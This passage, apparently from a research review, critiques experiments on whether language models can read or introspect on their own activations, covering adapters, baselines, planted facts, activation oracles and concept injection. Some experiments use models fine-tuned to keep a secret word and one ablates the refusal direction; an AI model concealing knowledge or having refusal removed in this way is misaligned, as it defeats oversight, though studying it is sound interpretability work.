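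Both results could be right despite these differences. A model's explanations may contain a little information that outsiders from other families don't supply, even if training can't make a model better than others at predicting how prompt edits affect it. It would be useful to run both designs with a closely related model as the outsider, such as a copy of the target trained from another seed.

### Guessing one's own temperature

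A language model nearly always picks its most likely next token at a low sampling temperature, and picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* treated a model's correct report of its own temperature as a simple case of introspection. Song and colleagues then tested this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models.

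Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then said whether its own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting.

In the second experiment, the models also judged sentences written by the other three. They were no more accurate about themselves than about the others. Barez and colleagues cite this as evidence against privileged access, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy was no better than chance in both cases, and a self-advantage cannot show up on a task that none of the models can do. The result does show that these models cannot reliably detect their own temperature.

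Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The model would have to infer the temperature from the presence of tokens it had assigned low probability. A model is better placed than an outsider to identify those tokens, so a version of the task that models can do above chance would be a fair test.

### Knowing one's own version and ability

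Even the newest models know little about which model they are. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. A model may have had no chance to learn this, since nothing in its processing would reveal whether the company named it Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

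Ability is a better test of self-knowledge because it depends on how the model works. Variengien found that recent models underestimate their own ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Access to the web and to code for testing themselves barely changed the models' estimates. Most of the changes came when models worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later model.

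Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from texts about earlier models than from their own behaviour. The experiments were quick and had no cross-model control. One could add a control by giving Haiku and Fable the same sample of Fable's work and asking each to estimate its score. If Fable's estimate were no more accurate than Haiku's, Fable's greater ability would not have given it better knowledge of that ability.

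## Held-out features, unusual features and facts that defy expectation

The result also depends on which features are tested. Most studies choose them at random from the same collection as the training features. An explainer can then score well by recalling a similar feature from its training, or by writing a label that fits many features. A larger explainer may be better at both. A fair test of reading therefore needs features unlike those in the training data, and ideally some for which the obvious answer is wrong.

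### What a random hold-out leaves in the training set

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned explainers on the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, they held out 50 features from each layer, for a total of 1,550. The rest, about 131,000 per layer or four million across the model, were available for training. Many held-out features probably closely resemble features in the training set. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so the SAEs for layers 15 and 16 may each have a feature for event handlers. If one is held out, the other is almost certainly in the training set.

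Labels also recur across features. Pepper and colleagues hold out a tenth of their 45,418 Goodfire features. A test feature labelled "The assistant should complete a code snippet" shares that label with 50 others, and on average 45 of those would be in the training set, so the explainer would already have been trained on the exact answer many times.

### Copying the nearest label

Li and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour baseline to measure how much of the score such resemblance could explain. For each test vector v, the baseline finds the most similar training vector and copies its label:

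E_NN(v) = D(argmax ⟨v_i, v⟩), over all v_i in S_train,

where S_train is the set of training features, ⟨v_i, v⟩ is the dot product of two vectors, and D looks up a feature's label. No language model is involved, so the baseline can't produce a description that isn't already among the training labels.

| Test | Nearest label | Untrained method, best of five scales | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
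| Held-out features, judge | 58.5 | 40.1 | 76.2 |
| Held-out features, simulator | 33.7 | 36.4 | 45.1 |
| Full activations, simulator | 38.9 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Activation differences, simulator | 18.5 | 21.0 | 32.0 |

On held-out features, copying the explanation of a similar feature gets 77 percent of the trained explainer's score from the judge. Only the 17.7-point difference is clear evidence that the explainer can do more than look up a similar feature.

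Some of the baseline's 58.5 points come from real resemblance between neighbours, and some from typical labels, which would get partial credit even if the neighbour were a random feature. Partial credit is fairly generous. Under the judge's instructions, "jazz musicians and concerts" gets four points out of five when the label is "references to music". Copying the label of a random training feature would show how many points come from typical labels alone, but Li and colleagues don't report that control.

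Publishing each test feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour would also help. If four million directions were scattered at random in 4,096 dimensions, the closest one to a test feature would have a cosine of about √(2 ln 4,000,000 / 4,096), or 0.09. Much higher values would indicate near-duplicates.

Copied labels score far above the untrained method with the judge but below it on all three simulator tests. As with fine-tuning, sounding like a label raises the judge's score more than the simulator's.

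Li and colleagues also ran the baseline with fewer training features, which leaves fewer near-duplicates. With 1,024 features per layer, the baseline's judge score falls to about 32 and the explainer's to about 54, so the explainer's lead grows from 18 to 22 points. On full activations, the lead grows from 11 to about 23 points. An explainer that worked mainly by copying should have lost as much as the baseline did. However, some of the explainer's remaining score comes from skill the model had before it trained on any labels.

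The baseline takes little enough compute to run beside every explainer, including the models other than the target in a cross-model comparison. On full activations, it beat both Qwen3-8B and the 70B Llama, even though they had received the same training on labels as the target.

### Splits that keep similar features apart

An experimenter can make copying harder by holding out whole groups of features instead of single ones.

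| Group held out together | What the explainer can no longer copy | What may still help it |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the same label or a paraphrase of it | An answer it has practised word for word | Similar features with different labels |
| A cluster of similar directions | The label of a near-duplicate | Typical labels |
| A block of neighbouring layers | Features specific to those layers | The same features in other layers |
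| A whole dictionary, meaning all features of one SAE | The habits of that SAE and its labels | Features that both SAEs contain |
| A topic, such as medicine | Training labels about that topic | The model's own knowledge of the topic |

Splitting features by layer is a weaker test than it seems, because a test feature can have close neighbours in the remaining layers. On Llama, Li and colleagues found that the baseline did better when it could copy from any layer than when it was limited to the test feature's own layer. On Gemma-2-9B the two versions scored about the same, at 32.4 and 33.1. The layer number also has little effect on the trained explainer's output. When Li and colleagues removed it from 100 prompts, 77 percent of the first ten tokens stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong number, 75 percent did. A layer split should therefore also drop any test feature that has a close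 neighbour in the remaining layers.

The experimenter can check any split by rerunning the nearest-neighbour baseline. If copying the nearest neighbour's label still scores well above copying a random training label, similar features remain in both the training and held-out sets.

On some test sets, copying a neighbour's labels works poorly even without a special split. Each of Pepper and colleagues' Wikipedia topics has its own labels, so the nearest neighbour of a held-out topic always has the wrong ones. In the retrieval test, copying could hardly ever rank the correct topic first. It could still place the correct topic among the closest 100, for example by giving one Russian composer another's label, so a top-100 result is weaker evidence than a first-place one.

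### Moving adapters between datasets

Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. Llama Scope and Goodfire are two dictionaries of SAE features for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the hit rate for these two, and for Wikipedia topics it gives the share of cases in which the correct topic came first. Every method had six candidates.

| Adapter | Trained on | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Wikipedia |
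|---|---|---|---|---|
| αh + b | Llama Scope | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| αh + b with a low-rank map | Llama Scope | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| αh + b | Goodfire | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| αh + b with a low-rank map | Goodfire | 43.6% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| αh + b | Wikipedia | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full-rank, Wh + b | Wikipedia | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| None (untrained method) | | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |

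The full-rank adapter, whose matrix W has 16.8 million trainable numbers, is by far the best on held-out Wikipedia topics but does worse than no training on both sets of SAE features. The adapter αh + b scores 14 points lower than the full-rank adapter on Wikipedia, but 17 and 15 points higher on the two sets of SAE features. With only a random hold-out, the full-rank adapter would have looked better.

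The same effect appears on a smaller scale when the dictionary changes. On Goodfire features, training αh + b on Goodfire labels raises its hit rate by 22.8 points over the untrained method, while training it on Llama Scope labels raises the rate by 15.7 points, or 69 percent as much. With the low-rank map added, training on Llama Scope labels gives only 30 percent of the gain from training on Goodfire labels.

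Label quality complicates these comparisons. The αh + b adapter trained on Goodfire does better on Llama Scope features than the adapter trained on Llama Scope itself. Pepper and colleagues suspect that Goodfire's labels are better or suit the chat model better. They scored the original labels in the same way and found hit rates of 50.8 percent for Goodfire and 36.6 percent for Llama Scope.

The SAE-trained adapters may have scored low on Wikipedia topics because SAE labels name broad categories, whereas the retrieval test requires a description that fits only one topic. When the correct topic only had to be among the closest 100, the αh + b adapter trained on Llama Scope succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for the untrained method. Researchers testing transfer have to allow for such differences in the form of descriptions before they treat a low score as a failure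 to read the vectors.

### Why the full-rank adapter fails elsewhere

Pepper and colleagues attribute the collapse to how many dimensions the vectors occupy. Most of the variance of the Wikipedia vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while the SAE features occupy nearly all 4,096.

The number of dimensions the vectors span affects how much the adapter can memorise. A map of the form Wh + b can send 4,097 vectors in general position to any outputs. If the vectors lie in 200 dimensions, that number drops to 201, and only about 0.8 million entries (4,096 × 200) affect the result, instead of 16.8 million. This would explain why a full-rank adapter memorises SAE features but learns a general rule for Wikipedia topics.

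It would also explain why that rule doesn't transfer. Training on Wikipedia determines how W maps about 200 directions but barely constrains how it maps the others, and most of an SAE feature's length may lie in those others. The adapter αh + b scales all directions equally, so it doesn't have this problem.

Pepper and colleagues tested another explanation, that having more labels could prevent memorisation, since each Wikipedia topic has about 17 labels and each SAE feature only one. When they trained a full-rank adapter on Wikipedia with one label per topic, its loss on held-out topics kept falling. When they gave each Goodfire feature five extra paraphrases of its label, the held-out loss still began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. So the number of labels is not the cause. However, SAE labels are also noisier than topic labels, and a flexible adapter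 can memorise noise. Training on SAE features chosen from a small subspace would test more directly whether the number of dimensions matters.

A simple adapter doesn't guarantee transfer. On Gemma-2-9B, the simple adapter αh + b, trained on Wikipedia, did worse than the untrained method on SAE features, and so did the two larger adapters.

The main concern in comparing model sizes is that the number of trainable numbers in a full-rank adapter grows with the square of the activation's length. The adapter for a model with 8,192-entry activations has 67 million, four times as many as the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, so it could gain more from memorising. Testing every size on a second dataset would expose this.

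### When the expected answer is also the right one

Pepper and colleagues also applied their Wikipedia adapter to ordinary activations in a test of unspoken reasoning. Llama completes a sentence such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the researchers check whether descriptions of its activations mention "Plato". The adapter's descriptions included the missing name for 91 percent of 500 prompts, compared with 56 percent for the untrained method and 66 percent for an adapter trained on SAE labels.

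In these figures, a prompt counts as solved if the name appears in any of 6,400 descriptions, ten for each combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions. Even among prompts that both methods solved, only 4.3 percent of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, compared with 0.4 percent for the untrained method.

The test also shares a weakness with the currency questions, because an explainer can recover only "The Republic" from the activation and supply "Plato" from its own knowledge. Ruling this out requires a target that holds a fact the explainer would not predict.

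### Giving the target different facts

Millicent Li and colleagues created such facts by inventing 72 people. Each had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the texts to make it the target. There were three versions:

- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
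- In the shuffled version, the same facts belong to different people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then processed a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA had to state the person's country, food and so on from the activations. The verbalizer had never trained on these people. The last two columns score the same kind of target, which had learned the shuffled facts, against two different answer keys:

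| Attribute | Original facts | Shuffled facts, scored on what the target learned | Shuffled facts, scored on the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer still gave the country that the name suggests. It had apparently recovered the name and guessed the country from it. With Ministral as both target and verbalizer, accuracy on countries fell from 1.00 on the original facts to 0.01 on unexpected ones like this. The original facts alone would have suggested that the verbalizer could read the target's beliefs about a person's country fairly well.

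Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 on sport and 0.27 on board games. But it again had one attempt per layer, and an ordinary Llama given the same number of attempts but no activations scored 0.19 on both.

On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on every attribute. The target had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about them with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the attribute. But a verbalizer is unlikely to write "Veloria" if it has never encountered the word, even when it can detect that the country is unfamiliar. The shuffled version is fairer because all the answers are ordinary words.

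A more serious objection is that the activations may not have contained the person's country. A model may store that fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a question calls for it. "My name is Mohammad Aziz" contains no question about countries, and the activations came from the first 15 layers. In a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, the researchers trained a linear classifier on layer 15. Its accuracy on new people was between 0.18 and 0.38, so the activations probably contained some information about the attributes, but not much that was easy to extract. The experiment therefore shows that a verbalizer may answer from stereotypes when the activation contains little relevant information, but not that it would ignore a fact that was clearly present.

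Millicent Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case. They taught the verbalizer about fantasy people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned about them. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but the LatentQA version averaged 0.27 across the six attributes. It averaged 0.24 when both models had learned fantasy facts, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference to the score.

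This design would be useful at several model sizes. A larger verbalizer is better at guessing which facts go with which names, so its score on the original version could rise even if it reads the target no better. In the shuffled version, the facts the target learned differ from the original ones. Better reading should therefore raise the score on the learned facts and lower the score on the original facts, while better guessing should do the opposite.

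### Secret words

The fact is more likely to be present in the activations of secret-word models, such as those of Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, because these models have learned to keep hinting at their word.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the largest test of this kind. They tested four activation oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle was tested on 20 secret words, with 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle per word, for a total of 6,000 samples. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt and none of the target's text. Without the activations, an oracle of any size would be right at most 5 percent of the time.

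The experimenters collected the oracle's answers in two ways. In free text, the oracle could write any answer. In forced choice, the experimenters calculated the probability that the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer.

| Oracle | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
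| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

All four oracles extract some information from the activations, but accuracy doesn't rise consistently with size. In free text, the larger Gemma is twice as accurate as the smaller one, while the larger Qwen is little more than half as accurate as the smaller. In forced choice, where the oracle has to choose from a list, both larger oracles do somewhat worse than the smaller ones. A researcher who tested only Gemma in free text would have reported a gain of more than 20 points that disappears in forced choice.

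The difference comes from generic answers. At least 98 percent of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, because the oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In 32 to 48 percent of these cases, forced choice produced the right word. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words take probability away from the specific answer, so the oracle can have information about the word without writing it. The free-text score therefore depends on both the oracle's reading ability and its tendency to give specific answers, and that tendency may change with model size for reasons unrelated to reading.

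The models compared differ in more than size. The larger ones belong to newer generations, different groups trained the oracles, and the activations came from different depths. Depth alone can determine the result. With activations from the middle of Qwen3.6-27B, its oracle was right only 6 percent of the time. Accuracy also varied tenfold between words. If its standard deviation across words were 30 percentage points, an average over 20 words would have a standard error of about 7 points, however many prompts the experimenters used. The small differences in forced choice could easily be due to chance.

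### Building a test set of unusual features

Each invented person or secret word needs its own fine-tuning. An experimenter who already has thousands of labelled features can avoid that work by looking for the ones that a guesser would miss.

1. Train one fixed language model to write the training labels without any vectors. This model rates the test features for every explainer size.
2. Calculate −log p(label) for each test feature, summed over the whole label. A high value means that the label is hard to predict. Do the same for a few paraphrases and keep the lowest value, so that a common idea in odd wording doesn't count as unusual.
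3. Repeat the calculation with the feature's broad category in the prompt, such as "programming", and use this second value for the ranking. Otherwise a feature may look unusual although anyone could guess its label from a weak hint.
4. Sort the features into equal groups, comparing labels of similar length, since long labels always have lower probabilities. The least predictable group is the unusual test set.
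5. Measure the matched and blind scores in each group at each size, and plot the activation gain against predictability.

The groups can reveal differences that an average hides. In this example, with invented numbers, each cell shows the matched score minus the blind score:

| Model | Predictable | Middle | Unusual | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56 − 40 = 16 | 38 − 20 = 18 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 16.3 |
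| 70B, first case | 80 − 55 = 25 | 54 − 28 = 26 | 21 − 5 = 16 | 22.3 |
| 70B, second case | 67 − 55 = 12 | 48 − 28 = 20 | 40 − 5 = 35 | 22.3 |

The two 70B models have the same average matched score, blind score and gain. In the first case, almost all the improvement is on features whose labels are easy to predict, which suggests that the larger model uses a hint better when the answer is an expected one. In the second case, the gain more than doubles on unusual features, which is much better evidence of reading because expectations help little there.

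With a ceiling of 100, the adjusted gain on predictable features in the second case is 0.27 for both models, so the drop from 16 to 12 doesn't mean that the larger model reads them worse. The ceiling also tends to make the gain larger on unusual features, even if a model reads every feature equally well, so the comparison that matters is between model sizes within a group of features.

### Unusual features or bad labels?

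Scores on unusual features may also stay flat as models get larger because the labels are wrong, or because the features respond to such a mixture of inputs that no short description fits. If a label is wrong, a model can't raise its score by reading the feature better.

Bad labels could hide part of an improvement on unusual features, but they can't explain the whole difference between unusual and predictable ones. In the first case above, the gain rose by 9 points on predictable features and 1 point on unusual ones. If reading had improved by 9 points on every well-labelled feature, a 1-point rise would mean that eight in nine unusual labels were useless. But with only one good label in nine, the average gain couldn't exceed about 11 points, and the 7B model already has 15.

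Unusual labels are also not obviously worse than typical ones. Li and colleagues describe a feature that responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its reference label, "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", sounds like many other labels, whereas their explainer produced a correct label about comparisons and contrasts. The code-snippet label is also both typical and useless. Ranking by predictability would put such features in the predictable group.

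Experimenters can check the labels with generation scoring, which tests a label against the feature's real activity. They could apply the same threshold to every group, keeping only features whose label reaches, say, an 80 percent hit rate, and report how many features each group loses. This would remove the event-handler feature with the code-snippet label. Among 3,243 held-out Llama Scope features, Pepper and colleagues found 87 for which no version of the label produced an activating text, although at least one self-generated description succeeded every time. These 87 features clearly have bad labels. They are only 2.7 percent of the total, but the count misses any feature that nobody has described correctly.

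Some of the failures that Li and colleagues examined involved features active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves few examples to write a label from. Comparing groups whose features are active equally often would keep rarity from being mistaken for unusual meaning. A second set of labels, written independently from different passages, would give a rough ceiling on how well an explainer could match the labels in each group. If the two sets agree only half as well on unusual features as on others, no explainer should be expected to match either set on the unusual features much better than the sets match each other.

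Planted facts avoid most of these problems because the experimenter knows the right answer. But the experimenter needs to check that the activations contain the fact. A classifier trained on the same activations can test this, as in the experiment with invented people. Running the classifier at every model size would show whether a larger explainer fails on an unexpected fact because it guesses or because its target had not yet retrieved the fact.

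## Comparing models of different sizes

Pepper and colleagues ran the most direct test of the effect of size. They trained adapters for four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and had each model describe its own activations for the same Wikipedia topics. To allow for differences in knowledge, they also had each model describe the topics from their names, and compared the scores of the two sets of descriptions.

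### Four sizes of Qwen-2.5

For each topic, they ran the model on a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas", recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average over all topics. They did this at every layer in the middle half of the model, for example layers 7 to 20 of 28. They then trained one full-rank adapter, Wh + b, on the vectors from all these layers, without including the layer number as an input.

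In the test, the model wrote a description of a held-out topic's vector at the scale used in training, with no selection among candidates. The retrieval test was the same as for Llama, with nearly 50,000 topics to choose from. The main measure is recall@100, the share of descriptions for which the right topic was among the 100 closest documents.

The comparison score comes from a task named after the party game Taboo. The model received the topic's name and had to describe the topic specifically enough for someone to guess it, without using the name, any part of it or an obvious synonym. Pepper and colleagues scored these descriptions with the same retrieval test and treated the result as a ceiling, reasoning that a model can't reveal more about a topic from its activations than it can say when asked.

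Averaged over layers, the trained adapters' recall@100 rose with every step in size, with no sign of levelling off at 72B. The Taboo score was higher at every size but levelled off at an intermediate size, so the gap narrowed. Recall@1 and the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right topic's position) followed the same pattern. Without training, recall@100 stayed below 2 percent at every size. Pepper and colleagues conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general capability.

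### Guessing and weak hints

Blind guessing explains almost none of this. A description that ignores the vector always retrieves the same 100 topics, so it is right for 100 of 49,637, or 0.2 percent, whatever the model's size. The activation gain therefore nearly equals the matched score. Pepper and colleagues don't report a shuffled run, but shuffling vectors across all topics would probably give a score close to 0.2 percent.

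To succeed at recall@100, a description only has to narrow the choice to about 1/500 of the topics, which takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits of information. Picking out the exact topic takes 15.6 bits. An explainer that recovered only "Russian composer" from the vector could often pass the easier test, and a larger model might pass more often by naming a more likely composer. Recall@1 also rose with size, which makes this less of a concern, though better guessing within a category can raise recall@1 too.

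Shuffling within categories, such as composers, would directly test whether larger models extract more detail. The gap between the matched and within-category scores would have to grow with model size to show that they do.

### Problems with the ceiling

The Taboo task is a text-only baseline with a handicap: the model gets the topic's name in text and none of its activations. The trained adapters scored below this baseline at every size. They recovered some of what the prompt had already stated, and larger models recovered more of it. This is evidence that the adapters can read the prompt's content, but not that they learn anything about the model beyond the words in its input.

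Taboo isn't a true upper limit, because either of two differences could let an adapter score higher. An adapter is allowed to name the topic, and its training labels often do, while a Taboo description must not. The adapters also train on descriptions from the same collection as the search documents, whereas the model gets no training for Taboo.

A flat Taboo score also does not show that knowledge has stopped growing. There is a limit to how well a description can identify a topic without naming it, however much the writer knows. Larger models may also follow the ban on using the name more strictly, and so lose points that a smaller model gains by including part of it.

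When a score is near its maximum, it is hard to say which of two abilities is growing faster. In an invented example, the adapter's score rises from 60 to 80 percent while the Taboo score rises from 97 to 99. The adapter improves ten times as much in percentage points. But its failures fall by half, from 40 to 20 percent, while Taboo failures fall by two thirds, from 3 to 1 percent. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the adapter gains 0.98 and Taboo gains 1.12, so knowledge appears to grow faster. A claim that one ability is growing faster should hold on both scales before anyone relies on it.

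Pepper and colleagues also compared the models on only the 1,559 topics for which all four models' Taboo descriptions retrieved the right topic first. This controls better for knowledge because it excludes topics that a small model has never learned. However, the filter treats knowledge as pass or fail. A 72B model may know far more than a 7B model about a topic that both can describe, and its activations may reflect that. The filter probably also favours famous topics with distinctive descriptions, which are the easiest to guess from a hint.

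### The best layer reverses the order of two models

The rise with size depends on averaging over layers. At each model's best layer, Pepper and colleagues measured a recall@1 of 32.3 percent for the 32B model and 39.9 percent for the 14B model. If these tests had about as many held-out topics as the Llama tests, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the choice of topics can't explain the difference, though a different training seed might.

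The reversal matters because these two models are the only pair with adapters of equal size. A full-rank adapter has d² + d trainable numbers, where d is the length of the activation:

| Model | Layers | Layers in the middle half | Length of activation | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28 | 14 | 3,584 | 12.8 million |
| 14B | 48 | 24 | 5,120 | 26.2 million |
| 32B | 64 | 32 | 5,120 | 26.2 million |
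| 72B | 80 | 40 | 8,192 | 67.1 million |

With the number of trainable parameters held equal, the larger model does better on the average over layers but worse at the best layer. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the 32B model represents topics unusually early. Its best layer was 24 of 64, or 38 percent of the way through, compared with 63 to 73 percent for the other models. They suspect that its additional layers mostly refine the output. If so, an average over the middle half of the layers depends partly on how many of them contain readable topics, which is weak evidence of how well the model explains itself.

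The growth in adapter size is probably a smaller problem than the table suggests. In separate tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, with six candidates per topic, a full-rank adapter reached a recall@1 of 52.6 percent, while αh + b with a rank-64 map reached 51.3 percent with 0.46 million trainable parameters. The full-rank adapter had 28 times as many parameters but scored only 1.3 points higher. However, αh + b without the map reached only 8.3 percent, so most of the success on this model depends on a learned map that treats different directions differently. Larger models could do better because this map is easier to learn for them, and their additional layers may help by supplying more training vectors per topic.

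Differences between model families are larger still. With six candidates, full-rank adapters reached a recall@1 of 93.7 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, 81.3 percent on Gemma-2-9B and 52.6 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B. A researcher who compared a small Qwen with a slightly larger Llama could easily have mistaken the difference between families for a large effect of size.

### Better explainers or clearer activations?

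All four Qwen models described only their own activations, so each increase in size changed both the explainer and the target. The 72B model's activations may contain more information about the topic, in a form that any explainer could use.

A linear probe would help to separate better explaining from better guessing. Pepper and colleagues trained such probes for the test of whether Llama's activations reveal a missing name, such as "Plato" in a sentence about *The Republic*. A probe maps an activation directly to a point in the embedding model's space, without a language model writing a description. At the best layer, the probe found the missing name for 67.0 percent of prompts, compared with 73.0 percent for the language model's descriptions. With all layers and positions combined, the figures were 85.6 and 91.0 percent. Much of the information could therefore be recovered without a language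 model to explain the activations.

Researchers could run the same probes on every size of Qwen. If the probes' recall rose about as much as the adapters' did, the likely cause would be clearer activations. If it stayed flat while the adapters' recall rose, that would point to better explainers. Having the 72B model describe the 7B model's vectors through a trained map would test the explainer more directly, because the vectors would stay the same.

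### From 8B to 70B on SAE features

Pepper and colleagues' other comparison across sizes uses Goodfire SAE features, and it has fewer controls. These are the hit rates in generation scoring, with six candidates per feature:

| Descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter αh + b | 59.2% | 66.8% | +7.6 |
| Adapter αh + b with a low-rank map | 55.2% | 69.7% | +14.5 |
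| Untrained method | 36.4% | 48.1% | +11.7 |
| Original label, six copies | 50.8% | 50.0% | −0.8 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 56.1% | 60.4% | +4.3 |

The apparent effect of model size is nearly twice as large with one adapter as with the other. As size increases, the benefit of training over the untrained method falls from 22.8 to 18.7 points for the simple adapter but rises from 18.8 to 21.6 for the one with a low-rank map.

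Almost everything else changes between the two columns. The 8B features come from layer 19, and the 70B features come from layer 50 of a different SAE with different labels. Each model also writes the texts that test its own descriptions. The score for copied labels is stable, which is some evidence that better text-writing doesn't have a large effect, but only if the two sets of labels are equally good. Choosing among six alternatives also helped more at 70B, where adding five paraphrases to the label raised the score by 10.4 points, compared with 5.3 at 8B. The adapters also had six alternatives.

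The features may also differ between the models. Coverage, the share of features for which at least one text was a hit, fell from 87.4 to 83.2 percent for the adapter with the low-rank map, from 69.1 to 61.9 percent for the untrained method, and from 89.5 to 79.8 percent for the paraphrases. Descriptions of the 70B features therefore produced no hits more often, but those that produced any hits did so more consistently. Better reading alone would not produce that combination, but narrower features might.

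Detection scores can't resolve this, because the passages needed to calculate them aren't public for the 8B Goodfire SAE. Even if the same model wrote the test texts for both sizes, the dictionaries would differ. This comparison is therefore much weaker than the one with Qwen, where all four models described the same topics and the same embedding model scored them.

### Concept injection across Claude models

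Concept injection tests a different ability, and scores on it don't rise steadily with capability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey compared nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 concepts. A model succeeded only if it reported the injection before naming the concept and remained coherent. Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength for each model and subtracted the model's false-alarm rate from its success rate.

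Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable of the nine models and did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials. Among the other seven, performance did not correlate strongly with capability. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so Opus 4 and 4.1 did not do better just by saying yes more often.

This is only indirect evidence about size. Anthropic has not published these models' parameter counts, and the two best-performing models were the newest Opus models, so their training was also newer. A success rate of 20 percent on 50 trials has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and choosing the best layer and strength for each model tends to inflate the result.

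The relation to capability also depends on the task. When Lindsey injected a word over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, every model could name the word and repeat the sentence at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. When models had to "think about" a word while writing something else, every model's activations represented the word, regardless of capability. A researcher could therefore find a strong trend or none, depending on the test of introspection.

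Lindsey also tested versions of the models with the same pretrained networks but different final training, designed to minimise refusals. Some gave many false alarms. Others, including versions of Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 3, detected injections significantly more often than they gave false alarms. The pretrained networks, without any final training, never detected injections more often than they gave false alarms. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it to respond, which can differ between two models of the same size.

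### When elicitation looks like scale

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues measured how large such differences can be. Most of their experiments use Gemma-3-27B, so the parameter count stays essentially the same while how readily the model reports an injection changes.

After researchers removed the direction in activation space that leads the model to refuse requests, its detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The rate at which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. Smaller and slightly larger models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

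Next, they trained a single bias vector, which they added to the model's activations in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with an injection in half of the trials. On 100 new concepts, the rate of detecting the injection rose by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting it and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. Like the constant term b in an adapter, the bias vector is the same in every trial, so it can only change how the model uses or reports information from elsewhere.

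Macar and colleagues also found a possible reason for the large effect. Gemma has features late in the network that promote the answer "No", and an injected concept weakens them through many earlier features. Restoring the late features to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the experimenters required the model to name the concept, its success rate fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. The model could therefore still use information about the concept while denying that anything was there.

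The training method had a large effect as well. Using OLMo-3.1-32B, they compared preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, with ordinary training on example answers. These are the detection rates minus the rates of false alarms:

| Training of the same 32B model | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Preferred answers as ordinary examples | −13.5 points |
| Preference training with the choices reversed | −21.8 points |
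| Preference training with the choices shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Standard preference training | +14.4 points |

The best and worst rows differ by 36 points, although model size is the same. Scores across the nine Claude models spanned about 20 points, on a stricter measure. A larger model that scores higher by default may therefore have the same underlying ability as a smaller one, but a weaker tendency to answer "No".

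Macar and colleagues have some evidence that size helps. Under their original prompt, Qwen3-235B detected injections more often than Gemma-3-27B, and a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. They consider this consistent with more robust introspection in larger models. But they compared only one model from each of two families, so the results could come from differences other than size.

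### High scores in small models

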